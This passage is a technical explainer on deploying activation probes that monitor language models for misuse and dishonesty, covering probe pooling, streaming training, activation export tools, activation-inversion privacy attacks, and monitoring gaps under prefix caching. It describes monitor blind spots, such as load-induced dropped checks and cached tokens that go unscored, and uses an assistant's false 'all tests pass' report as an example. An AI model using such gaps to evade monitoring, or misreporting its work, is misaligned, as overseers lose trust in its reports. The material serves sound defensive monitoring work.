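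Taking a maximum avoids dilution because harmless text can't lower the highest score, but every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token had an independent one in ten million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off a false alarm about 9% of the time. Real scores are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. A MultiMax probe with twenty heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The ten-token window is a compromise, because averaging neighbouring scores removes some isolated spikes while taking the maximum still protects a short attack from dilution.

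The thresholds explain some of these differences. Kramár and colleagues set them on short prompts and weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. In an earlier round they had used a ratio of fifty. With the thresholds from that round, the moving-average probe flagged 4.19% of the long harmless prompts and missed 4.76% of the attacks, a much more usable result, but the mean probe missed every attack. At most 436 long attacks remained after the researchers removed those that overlapped with the training data, so the gap between 0.4% and 3.03% is at most a dozen cases.

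The windowed probe is also weaker elsewhere, missing 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to hide their purpose.

In the test that hasn't been run, the relevant text could be just as small a share of the session, since a false sentence of 12 tokens in a session of 20,000 is also 0.06%. But the operator knows where the assistant's final report begins and can average over that message alone. Someone screening for misuse can't narrow the text this way, because an attacker can put the request anywhere.

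### Training a probe to score unfinished text

To stop a bad answer partway, a service has to score it before it is complete. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), many streaming monitors do this badly because developers train them on complete answers and then run them on partial ones. The paper's own monitor, trained with labels for individual tokens as well as whole responses, reached a macro F1 score (the average across classes of a measure that combines precision and recall) of more than 0.95 after seeing, on average, the first 18% of a response.

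Token labels are laborious to produce, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use only one label per exchange. This causes a problem if the probe is trained to predict that label at every token. For example, two coding sessions might be identical up to the last message, in which the assistant either admits that it ran no tests (y = 0) or reports that all tests pass (y = 1). The shared text is then labelled 0 in one session and 1 in the other, so the loss on it is lowest when the probe outputs 0.5. Its score should be low, however, because it contains nothing false.

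Their training differs from the ordinary kind in two ways. The first is logit smoothing. The logit is the value z = w·x + b before the sigmoid, and the probe averages it over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

A single token with a freakishly high value then has much less effect. The second is a softmax-weighted loss,

loss = Σ_t p_t × (cross-entropy of y and sigmoid(z̄_t)), with p_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_k e^(z̄_k/τ),

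where the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. They set it to 1.

Suppose that in the second session the probe gives z̄ = −5 to 1,000 tokens of shared text and z̄ = 3 to ten tokens around the false claim. Those ten tokens hold 97% of the weight, so the probe's low scores on the shared text incur almost no penalty, even though the session's label is 1. In the honest session, a high score anywhere would get most of the weight and a heavy penalty. This weighting suits a streaming service, where one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

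Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the share of successful attacks, and using both lowered it most. The probe did better than a small external classifier and nearly as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

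They replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average when the probe is in use, but did not try training with the exponential one. They also cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so their results are compatible with the false alarms that the Gemini team found in far longer prompts with a differently trained probe. Harmful instructions tend to run for paragraphs, but a false claim such as "all tests pass" takes up only a few tokens, and averaging over 16 would dilute its score. A developer who wants to detect dishonesty may therefore need a shorter window.

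### One layer or all of them

The probe in that test read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. Versions that read fewer layers all did worse. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern for tool use, where reading all layers gave an AUROC 0.024 to 0.033 higher than the better of the middle and last layers. That probably overstates the advantage a little, since they did not search for the best single layer. Their largest probe had 663,552 weights and only 900 training examples, so it depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that stops the probe from memorising its training data.

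Capturing every layer can be expensive if the operator stores the activations first. The 128 MiB buffer that one layer needs for a large prefill chunk would grow to 10 GiB for eighty layers, which an engine would much rather spend on the KV cache. A linear probe can avoid this because its score splits into one part per layer:

w·x = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_L·x_L.

Each layer can compute its own dot product while its activation is still in memory and add the result to a running sum, so the buffer holds one number per token. The operator has to insert a small operation at every layer and, if the model is spread over several GPUs in sequence, pass the sum from each GPU to the next. Blum and colleagues' measurements suggest that a well-built tool can do this with a slowdown of a few percent.

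This shortcut works only for probes that add up separate contributions. A probe that runs a nonlinear network on the joined activations needs them all at once. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer halfway through the model and did not compare it with a probe on all layers, so their results don't show how much a multi-layer probe would have helped with Gemini. One layer is the sensible choice for a first deployment, and adding the others is worth testing if the probe misses too much.

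### Larger classifiers on the same activations

An operator with spare computing time can use a more powerful classifier on the activations, and the modest first step is to add polynomial terms. A linear probe adds up the effect of each entry separately, so it can't represent two entries that matter only in combination. A second-degree term includes products of pairs of entries. At a width of 8,192 there are 33.6 million distinct pairs, so a practical version has to restrict which products it uses. Kramár and colleagues cite work by Oldfield and others that turns the terms into a cascade, in which the probe computes the less demanding terms for every input and the more demanding ones only where the result is still uncertain. Stopping early may save less computation in a live engine than in theory, because a recorded CUDA graph repeats the same operations for the whole batch unless the developer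 makes some of them switchable.

A more complex probe runs a small transformer over many tokens and layers together. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar et al., 2026) compared five classifiers that detect when Llama-2-7B gives an answer its source text doesn't support. All five used activations from 32 layers at up to 96 generated tokens, or 24 MB per answer. The simplest averaged all the activations into one vector and reached an AUROC of 0.744 on held-out questions. Another averaged over tokens but kept the layers separate, and reached 0.807. The best used one transformer within each layer and a second across layers, and reached 0.858.

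The AUROC gain from 0.744 to 0.858 is substantial, and the extra time was small. The simplest classifier took 1.3 milliseconds and the slowest 6.7, against 4.3 seconds to generate an answer. The slowest was not the most accurate. However, each classifier ran only once, after the answer was complete. Running the slowest after each of 96 tokens would take 0.64 seconds, or about 15% of the generation time, and the percentage would be higher on a faster engine. A transformer that compares every position with every other also has no equivalent of the two-number update. These classifiers are better suited to checking finished answers than to interrupting unfinished ones. The labels for what the source text supports came from another language model, Mistral-7B, so the AUROC figures measure agreement with that model's labels.

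Cunningham, Peng and colleagues went further and reused nearly the whole served model. Their classifier feeds the activations from just before the final layer into a second, retrained copy of that layer. They add a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether the dialogue contains harmful biological information, and train the copied layer to complete the reply with "harmful" or "not". The original layer still produces the answers users see, so the classifier can't affect their quality.

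They trained it on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and compared it with ordinary classifiers built from smaller models of the same family. They measured performance with a version of AUROC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range in which a live service has to operate. The results below use the classifiers' approximate computation as a share of the served model's.

| Method | Approximate cost | Performance |
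|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | below the smallest separate model, which costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | between separate models that cost 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe on an added question | 3% | about the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | about the same as a separate model that costs 25% |

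Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made up the illustrative figures. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, a copied layer would add about an eightieth of the model's computation, or 1.75 billion operations per token. That is a thousand times as many operations as an attention probe needs, but less than a quarter of what a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs. The copied layer also computes its own keys and values, which take up another 82 MB in a 20,000-token session, given the KV cache dimensions from the first section.

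Retraining two, four, eight or sixteen layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. This suggests that by its last layer, the served model has already computed most of what is needed to recognise a harmful request, and that the classifier needs only modest computation to use it. The tests covered only prompts, and the attack writers were targeting other defences. An attacker who could test attacks on this classifier directly might find weaknesses that the comparison doesn't show.

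Two designs apply the same idea while the model is writing. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether the activations are drifting from their usual course in safe answers to similar prompts. It had a higher AUROC than Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate model built to moderate streamed text. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes one classifier that uses the same activations to predict the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk of invented facts.

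### Classifying with the draft module

Many recent models also come with a draft module that a classifier can use. This small module is built for speculative decoding, in which it predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass, which is faster than producing them one at a time. In Qwen3.5, the draft module is a single transformer layer that takes the main model's final activations and the token embeddings as input, and keeps its own KV cache for the whole text.

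Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, use this module as a classifier. They give it a learned vector (a soft prompt) in place of the next token's embedding. The module processes this vector, attending to everything in its cache, and a linear probe scores the output. Training adjusts only the soft prompt and the probe's weights, about 8,200 numbers in total for Qwen3.5-9B. A longer version repeats the step with up to five soft prompts, each time feeding the previous output back in. Several classifiers can share the same cache.

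Speculative probing matched or beat a MultiMax probe in 8 of 16 comparisons across four tasks and four models, taking the best of three soft-prompt lengths each time. It won 6 with a single soft prompt throughout, which is the fairer comparison for someone who has to choose the length in advance. On detecting user instructions that contradict the operator's, it reached 91.3% accuracy with Qwen3.5-27B, against 93.5% for MultiMax. The most encouraging result came from one test on one model, in which a classifier for unsafe prompts was moved to a new dataset without retraining. MultiMax's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while speculative probing with two soft prompts went from 78.2% to 79.0%. However, accuracy on evenly balanced data is weak evidence of performance at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

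The method depends on a good draft module. MiniCPM4.1-8B's developers trained its draft module after finishing the main model, and on one task speculative probing with that module did worse than a simple network applied to the last token's activation. Each type of module was tested with only one model family, so the difference could be due to the quality of the draft module, the main model or both.

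Zhang and colleagues call the added overhead negligible, but they support this with formulas and report no measured latency. Ignoring constant factors, one reading with one soft prompt takes d² + nd operations for a text of n tokens, whereas MultiMax takes 100nd for the whole text. At n = 20,000 and d = 4,096, that is about 100 million operations against 8.2 billion, so speculative probing needs far less compute if the operator wants one verdict at the end. MultiMax, however, gives an updated verdict at every token, using about 0.4 million operations each time. A fresh reading of the draft module's cache takes about 240 times as many operations as one of these updates at 20,000 tokens. For monitoring an answer as it is generated, speculative probing is therefore computationally efficient only if the operator takes a reading every few hundred tokens, or at natural breaks such as the end of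 a message or just before a tool call.

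## Moving and storing activations outside the GPU

A probe that runs inside the engine only has to send out its score, a few bytes per request. That is enough for most live monitoring. Whole activations have to leave the GPU when someone wants to train a new probe, or when an auditor wants to test one built after the model wrote its answer. A large classifier may also run better on another machine, where it does not take GPU time from users' requests.

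### How much data there is

The size of an export in bytes is

tokens × layers × width × bytes per number.

Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream has 8,192 entries per token, so at 16 bits one layer takes 16 KB per token and all 80 layers take 1.3 MB. That is four times the size of the model's KV cache, which stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer (keys and values for 8 heads of size 128). For the programmer's session of 20,000 tokens, one layer takes 328 MB and all 80 take 26 GB.

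Training sets are far larger. Much of the published experience comes from training draft modules for speculative decoding, since these modules learn from the main model's activations. vLLM's *Train a Speculator* estimates the disk space such a project needs, and PyTorch's *TorchSpec* does the same for very long texts. Goodfire needed its activations to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts.

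| Export | Tokens | Layers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text, model of width 4,096 (vLLM) | 8,192 | 4 | 268 MB |
| 50,000 such texts (vLLM) | 410 million | 4 | 13 TB |
| One text, Kimi K2.5 (PyTorch) | 131,072 | 4 | 7 GB |
| 100,000 such texts (PyTorch) | 13 billion | 4 | 700 TB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Goodfire) | 3 billion | 1 | 33 TB, compressed |

Compression doesn't help much. It reduced the size of Goodfire's data by about a quarter, assuming Kimi K2 Thinking has the same width as Kimi K2.5, which is 7,168. At that width, the data would have taken 43 TB uncompressed.

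Keeping the text and recomputing activations when needed is often better than storing them. At roughly four bytes of text per token, Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would fit in 12 GB. Recomputing the activations requires only prefill, but prefill on a model this large takes a lot of compute. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU node, so the whole job took ten nodes about six hours. Storing activations makes more sense for someone who will reuse them many times or is about to lose access to the model.

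### Copying without making the model wait

Copying each activation to the CPU as soon as its layer finishes, and waiting for the copy to arrive, is the obvious way to export activations, but it is very slow. Yu and colleagues tested an early version of vLLM Hook that worked this way and saved every layer's output. At one request per second, the median time to first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds for plain vLLM. IBM has since redesigned the tool, so these figures apply to the method and not to the current version.

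Goodfire avoided the wait by splitting the work into stages. The forward pass copies the activation into a spare buffer on the GPU, which is fast because the data stays in GPU memory, and adds a small note about it to a queue. One CPU thread reads the notes and fetches the data, and another sorts, compresses and writes it to disk. The model can start on the next layer while this happens.

DMI-Lib, the general-purpose tool by Yu and colleagues, follows the same plan but also works with CUDA graphs and during decode. It handles each forward pass as follows:

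1. Before the pass starts, DMI-Lib lists on the CPU which requests and tokens it will capture and what shape each tensor will have. The engine has already scheduled the batch, so it knows all this in advance.
2. During the pass, a copy operation recorded in the CUDA graph writes each tensor into a ring buffer on the GPU. A ring buffer is a fixed block of memory that the writer fills from beginning to end and then starts again, overwriting data that the reader has already collected. It is separate from the KV cache, so a burst of captured data can't take memory away from users' requests.
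3. When a copy is complete, the GPU writes a 64-byte descriptor containing the data's position and length, with a flag to show that it is ready. The descriptors are in memory that the CPU can check cheaply.
4. A CPU thread watches for these flags. Once enough data has built up, or a time limit has passed, it starts one large transfer to pinned memory. This is CPU memory that the operating system may not move, so the GPU's hardware can write to it directly while the model keeps running.
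5. A second thread moves the data to ordinary memory, because pinned memory is scarce.
6. DMI-Lib matches each block of data with the next item on its list, cuts the batch into pieces belonging to individual requests, and sends them to a database.

The last step works because the captures always happen in the order DMI-Lib listed them. The GPU therefore never has to handle request names, which would require instructions from the CPU mid-pass. If a model is spread over several GPUs, each GPU has its own ring buffer and labels its data with its place in the arrangement, so the pieces can be joined later.

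Capturing activations can slightly change the model's answers, because it forces the engine to write out a tensor that an optimised kernel might otherwise have kept at higher precision until the next operation. When Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM, capturing the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, but capturing attention queries and keys at 16 bits changed it. This is reassuring for residual-stream probes, although the test covered only one small model.

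### What DMI-Lib costs

In offline tests on an H100, DMI-Lib slowed generation by 0.4% to 6.8% when it captured seven tensors in every layer. PyTorch hooks capturing the same tensors slowed it by 34% to 60%, and nnsight by 54% to 71%. These slowdowns are relative to Hugging Face Transformers, and the same delay per token would be a larger percentage on a faster engine such as vLLM.

The online tests used vLLM, with DMI-Lib exporting every layer's hidden states (the usual name for activations in these tools). Yu and colleagues reported an average overhead of about 6% under moderate load. Time per output token rose by less than 10% at up to 16 requests per second, for instance from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds on Llama-3.1-8B. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM engine has a debugging feature that can export the same data, but it waits for the transfer at every step. With this feature, Qwen3-4B took 9.3 milliseconds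 per token at one request per second, compared with 4.5 for plain vLLM.

The amount of data in these online tests was modest. The average request in ShareGPT, one of the conversation datasets Yu and colleagues used, has 211 prompt tokens and 549 output tokens. At 16 such requests per second, Llama-3.1-8B produces about 3 GB of hidden states per second. The PCIe link between the H100 and the CPU can carry up to about 64 GB per second in each direction.

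Yu and colleagues also ran DMI-Lib with Python callbacks in place of its ring buffer. The overhead rose from 5% to 64% in decode and from 1.4% to 22% in prefill. Nearly all of this overhead came from slower computation rather than data transfer, because the callbacks prevented CUDA graph replay. Reserving 2 GB for the ring buffer reduced the largest batch that fitted on an 80 GB GPU with a compiled version of Qwen3-14B from 124 requests to 116. Writing all the data to a database on disk made a run about 5% longer than discarding it on arrival.

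ProjectDMX's *DMI*, the tool's public repository, describes the tool as a research preview whose interfaces may change. The tool supports Transformers and vLLM for a few model families, and SGLang support is in progress.

### When the GPU produces data faster than it can send it

The ring buffer can absorb a short burst, but a larger one is no cure for sustained overload. If the captures produce p gigabytes per second and the link carries c, a buffer of B gigabytes fills in

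B / (p − c) seconds.

With p = 80, c = 50 and B = 2, the buffer fills in 67 milliseconds. Doubling its size only delays this by another 67 milliseconds.

Yu and colleagues deliberately created this situation by turning on all 325 of their capture points during prefill. The overhead was 575% to 726%, so the work took roughly seven to eight times as long. The overhead with ordinary PyTorch hooks was only slightly higher, at 807%. Much of the data probably came from attention patterns, which contain a number for each head and each pair of tokens, so they grow with the square of the text's length. A probe on the residual stream doesn't need these patterns. With a small set of capture points, the overhead in the same test was 13% to 32%.

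The best remedy is therefore to capture less data. Switching off a capture point before the run removes its copy operation from the CUDA graph. An operator can also reduce the data on the GPU before moving it. For example, averaging over tokens shrinks one layer's activations in the programmer's session from 328 MB to 16 KB, but the average can't be used to train an attention probe.

If there is still too much data, DMI-Lib can follow one of two policies. Under the completeness policy, the model waits before its next pass until the buffer has room. Under the best-effort policy, DMI-Lib stops recording some of the requests. The CPU updates a list of requests to keep recording, which the copy operation reads on each replay. By default, DMI-Lib stops recording the newest requests first, because the older ones are closer to yielding a complete record, but the operator can prioritize particular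 requests instead. In one test, the best-effort policy cut the overhead from 692% to 56%, which would still be unacceptable in most live services.

If a safety probe depends on the export, dropping data is dangerous because it leaves requests unchecked when the service is busiest, and an attacker might be able to create that load. Stalling keeps the check complete but makes every user wait. A live probe should avoid both problems by computing its score on the GPU. Some loss is tolerable for training data, but dropping the newest requests under load leaves the sample with too little traffic from busy periods.

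Moving activations is easier when no user is waiting. LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* (2026) describes a system for training draft models in which separate SGLang servers process saved conversations and send the activations to the trainer. The servers pause when too many samples are waiting and resume when the trainer has caught up. If one server fails, its unfinished conversations go to the others. The same arrangement would work for training a probe on saved transcripts, and it keeps the work off the machines that serve users.

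### The extraction feature built into vLLM

vLLM has had its own way to export hidden states since version 0.18.0. Its developers wanted to avoid adding work for the many users who would never need it, so they built the feature almost entirely from existing parts.

vLLM could already pass hidden states from the main model to a draft model, and it could already copy a KV cache to disk or to another machine through a component called a KV connector. The new feature adds a dummy draft model that predicts nothing. It receives hidden states from the chosen layers and writes them into its own KV cache, in the place where keys and values would normally go. A KV connector then saves this cache to a file. vLLM handles the hidden states with the memory management it uses for any other cache, which saved the developers from writing a second system for batches and interrupted requests.

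The hidden states use GPU memory that could otherwise hold real keys and values. On Llama-3.3-70B, a token's KV cache takes 328 KB, and each exported layer adds 16 KB, or 5%. Exporting four layers would noticeably reduce the room for users' text. The dummy model also takes up the setting where an operator would name a real draft model, so a server set up this way presumably can't use speculative decoding.

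vLLM was open about the limits of the first release. It saved hidden states only for the prompt, which ruled out any probe that reads the model's answer unless someone submitted the finished answer again as a prompt. The only available connector wrote to disk and blocked other work while it did so.

Both limits have since eased. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* now documents an option to include the answer's tokens, and a pool of eight threads writes the files in the background. It is less clear whether extraction works with chunked prefill. A note on the page still says the two are incompatible, but the current examples no longer switch chunked prefill off, as those in an earlier edition did. An operator should test the combination, because without chunking, one user's very long prompt can delay everyone else's answers.

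vLLM's *Multi-Node Training* explains how to send the activations to another machine instead, by replacing the disk with Mooncake, a store that passes data directly between machines over the network. The guide is meant for training draft models, but a probe on a separate server would need much the same transfer. One layer of the programmer's session would take about 26 milliseconds to send at 100 gigabits per second, and all 80 layers would take about two seconds.

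### DMI-Lib against vLLM's feature

ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares the two tools on Qwen3-4B. The figures are losses in prefill throughput on a single A100.

| Batch size | vLLM's extraction | DMI-Lib | vLLM's loss as a multiple of DMI-Lib's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 34.9% | 10.7% | 3.3 |
| 8 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 5.8 |
| 16 | 41.1% | 2.4% | 17.1 |
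| 32 | 41.7% | 2.7% | 15.4 |

The DMI-Lib team ran this test on its own tool. The advantage is small for a single request, and the test leaves out decode and storage overhead. vLLM's feature also exported 37 hidden states per token, far more than most probes need. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* adds that vLLM's feature covers only prompt tokens, which is no longer true.

The 37 hidden states that vLLM exported take 189 KB per token, so at batch size 32 it was exporting less than 3 GB per second. An A100's link to the CPU can carry about ten times that, so the slowdown must have come from how vLLM handled the data. DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much per token, including queries, keys and MLP activations. At its measured speed of 23,995 tokens per second, that would be 59 GB per second, nearly twice what the link can carry. The 2.7% figure therefore probably doesn't include moving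 all the captured data to the CPU. The result is good evidence that DMI-Lib can capture data on the GPU with little slowdown, but weaker evidence about exporting it.

### Recovering a user's text from stored activations

A file of activations can reveal the text it was computed from, so it is not anonymous. vLLM's feature saves the token IDs in the same file as the hidden states, so anyone with the model's public tokeniser can read the text immediately. Even if the operator deletes the IDs, an attacker can work them out from the activations.

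*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token, except with weights that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of producing. The paper's method for recovering text needs the model's weights and every token's activation at one layer. For each token in order, it runs the model on the text recovered so far plus one candidate after another, and keeps the candidate whose activation matches the stored one. This works because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

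The method uses gradients to choose promising candidates, because trying the whole vocabulary for each token would be slow. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it had to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. It recovered every ten-token prompt in the test exactly, taking about nine minutes each on average. At that rate, a 20,000-token session would take nearly two weeks on one GPU, which is too slow for bulk surveillance but feasible for someone interested in a particular person. Rounding the activations offers little protection, because the method still works with any error smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

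Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2, a small, old model, and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Most errors were in common function words, and the search recovered content words almost perfectly. An incomplete recovery could therefore still expose the names and figures that matter most.

Attackers can also recover longer texts from activations. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reconstruction had a token-matching F1 score of 86.88 out of 100, which combines the share of recovered tokens that were correct with the share of original tokens that were found. A second attack did not need the model's weights. It used activations collected for the attacker's own texts to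 train another model to translate activations back into text, and reached an F1 score of 81.6 on inputs of about a thousand tokens.

One attacker Dong and colleagues consider is an outside safety auditor who receives activations legitimately and secretly keeps them. An audit that shares activations instead of users' conversations may therefore still reveal those conversations. The researchers tested several defences, including noise and coarser rounding, and found that none stopped the second attack without badly damaging the model's usefulness. Noise may do less harm when activations are exported for a probe, because the operator could add it only to the exported copy and leave the user's answer unchanged. The probe would still have to work on activations noisy enough to defeat the attack.

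Exporting less also helps, though it is hard to say how much. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that even the last token's activation identifies the whole prompt, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover the text from it for future work. Averaging activations may not be safe, since earlier researchers have recovered text from the single vectors that embedding models produce for whole passages. A probe's score is too small to contain the conversation, but it is still a possibly damaging record about a user.

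Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should carry the same data-protection duties as the prompts they came from. Hamburg's data protection commissioner doubted whether a model's weights contain personal data, but they point out that this reasoning concerned training data rather than activations computed for a user. Their argument comes from computer scientists and is not a legal ruling, but the technical case is strong enough that an operator would be unwise to assume stored activations are exempt.

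Activations should then have the same access controls and expiry date as the transcripts, and a user's deletion request has to reach both. Deletion requires every record to keep a link to the request that produced it, even inside a compressed archive of many terabytes. Keeping activations only briefly is simpler. *Speculators v0.5.0* (Schmitt-Ulms, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training setup in which vLLM writes each file to disk or memory and the trainer deletes it after loading it. vLLM's export feature leaves this cleanup to the client and by default saves the files in the server's general temporary directory, where a forgotten export could easily outlast the conversation it came from.

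## Tokens a probe misses or misreads under caching and speculative decoding

A probe that averages its scores over a conversation, or takes the highest one, needs one activation for each token. Two common speedups interfere with this. Prefix caching skips tokens the engine has already processed, so the probe gets no activations for them. Speculative decoding produces activations for drafted tokens that never appear in the answer.

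### How a prefix cache finds reusable text

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes the procedure, which works on the same 16-token blocks as the KV cache:

1. The engine cuts the prompt into blocks.
2. For each full block, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. Anything else that would change the keys and values, such as an attached image, also goes into the hash.
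3. It looks up the hashes in order and, as *Building py-kvcache* (2026) notes, stops at the first mismatch.
4. It reuses the stored keys and values for the matching blocks and starts prefill at the next token.
5. As prefill and decode fill new blocks, the engine registers their hashes too, so a later request can reuse the model's answers as well as its prompts.

Since each hash includes the one before it, a match on the fiftieth block means all fifty blocks are the same. Partly filled blocks never match, so in vLLM's example, with blocks of four tokens, a request that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one reuses only eight. SGLang searches a tree of token sequences instead, according to LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), but the consequence for a probe is the same.

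Tokens that match a cached prefix don't pass through the model's layers again. Their keys and values are still in memory, but their residual stream is not. One layer's keys and values can't replace it, since in Llama-3.3-70B they hold only a quarter as many numbers. A vLLM feature request from February 2026, *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O (Multi-round / Service Scenarios)*, reports that for a 57-token prompt the engine returned 57 activations without caching and 25 with it. The 32 missing tokens would fill exactly two cache blocks of the default size, 16 tokens.

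### Scoring an agent that resends its history

A coding agent calls the model again after almost every command, and each call contains the whole conversation so far. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. The cache supplied 95.7% of all input tokens. The median call had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new ones and 214 tokens of output, so a probe would typically get fresh activations for about 1% of the text.

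Other services cache less. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) found that, in Microsoft's production traffic, the cache supplied 80% of the context in a research agent and 27% in an enterprise chat service.

Most cached tokens went through the model when they first arrived, and a probe could have scored them then, but the scores are lost when the request ends unless the operator saves them. Suppose the programmer's session has reached 20,000 tokens, all of them cached, and the next call adds 300. The operator set the probe's threshold for an average over the whole session, but the probe now has only 300 values of w·x. If the software divides their sum by 20,300, it treats every old token as if it had scored zero. If it divides by 300, it gets the average for the new tokens only.

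The score would also depend on when the user replies. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses came between the end of an answer and the user's next message, because people often take longer to reply than the provider keeps the cache. The probe would therefore score the full session if a programmer replied after the cache expired, but only the last few hundred tokens if they replied at once.

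A worse gap can occur if the operator runs the probe on only some requests. A request without the probe can fill the cache with text that a later request, with the probe on, reuses, so the probe scores that text in neither request. This follows from how a shared cache works, though how often it happens would depend on the service.

Caching doesn't affect tokens the model is generating, because the engine computes an activation for each one when it feeds the token back in during decoding. A probe that checks the programmer's assistant for a false test report can therefore score the report as the model writes it. The exception is the last token, which the engine samples but never feeds back. This token is usually the end-of-answer marker, but it is part of the text if the answer hits a length limit.

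### ProbeX's measurements

*ProbeX* tested SGLang's prefix cache with prompts that shared a long opening. A probe on the last prompt token was unaffected because the engine always computes that token to choose the first token of the answer. The activation the probe read was almost identical to the one without caching (cosine similarity 0.99997). Probes on earlier tokens missed 94.4% of their positions. Forcing the model to recompute the cached text restored those positions but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

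The test covered only one workload, and the 94.4% mostly reflects how much text the prompts shared. But it is close to the cache hit rate Zhu and colleagues found in real coding sessions, where recomputation could slow serving far more than in ProbeX's test. Of the 54.9 billion input tokens in those sessions, the providers had to prefill only 2.34 billion, so recomputing everything would multiply prefill work by about 23. Throughput would fall by a smaller factor, because decode also takes time.

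### Ways to cover the cached tokens

Reading only the last token avoids the problem without extra computation. That token's activation can draw on the earlier text through attention, but it may not contain everything the probe needs. *Before the Last Token* trained such probes on plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts and tested them on three models. The probes caught most of the plainly harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks in which earlier tokens contained evidence a probe could have used. For honesty checks, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a follow-up question after a tool call. The question's tokens are new, so they always produce activations.

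Recomputation makes more sense for selected requests. vLLM has a per-request setting that skips reading the cache, and it turns this on when a client asks for the probability of each prompt token, because cached tokens would otherwise be missing from the result. An operator could also turn it on for requests that need closer review, or for a small random sample to check that stored scores match fresh ones.

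The operator can also store activations. vLLM-Omni, the branch of vLLM for models that handle speech and images, does this because one stage of such a model passes its activations to the next. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models*, it reserves CPU memory with one slot for every slot in the KV cache. When a request reuses a block, vLLM-Omni looks up the stored activations by the block's number and joins them to the newly computed ones. It stores only the stage's final hidden states, so a probe on a middle layer would need a modified version. vLLM's extraction feature can store chosen layers, but it keeps them in GPU memory.

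One layer's activations for the 119,000 cached tokens of a median coding call would take up 1.95 GB, at 16 KB per token. Copying them back to the GPU would take at least 30 milliseconds per call over an H100's PCIe link.

Storing the probe's output takes far less space. A linear probe's score uses four bytes per token, or 476 KB for the same 119,000 tokens. An attention probe with ten heads needs r and u for each head, or 80 bytes per token.

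A running state is even smaller, and the operator needs to save it only at the end of each full block, because a cache hit always ends there. The attention probe's twenty numbers take 80 bytes per block, or 5 bytes per token. The linear probe's sum takes 4 bytes per block, because the token count follows from the block's position. The block's hash is a natural label for the saved state, since it identifies all the text that the state summarises. When a request matches 1,250 blocks, the probe loads the state saved after block 1,250 and continues from the next token.

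| Remedy | Extra memory per cached token | Extra work for the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only the last token | none | none | measured by *ProbeX*, with missed jailbreaks in *Before the Last Token* |
| Recompute the prompt | none | full prefill | about 2.2 times lower throughput in *ProbeX* |
| Store one layer's activations | 16 KB | none | works in vLLM-Omni for final hidden states; memory calculated |
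| Store each token's score | 4 bytes (linear), 80 bytes (ten-head attention) | none | calculated |
| Store the running state per block | 0.25 bytes (linear), 5 bytes (ten-head attention) | none | calculated |

The two score caches look clearly best for a live probe, although no measurements of them seem to be public. LMSYS has built a very similar cache for model state. Some recent models replace most of their attention layers with layers that compress all earlier text into a fixed-size state. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026) describes saving this state at the end of each prefill chunk and at regular intervals during decode, so that later requests can resume from it.

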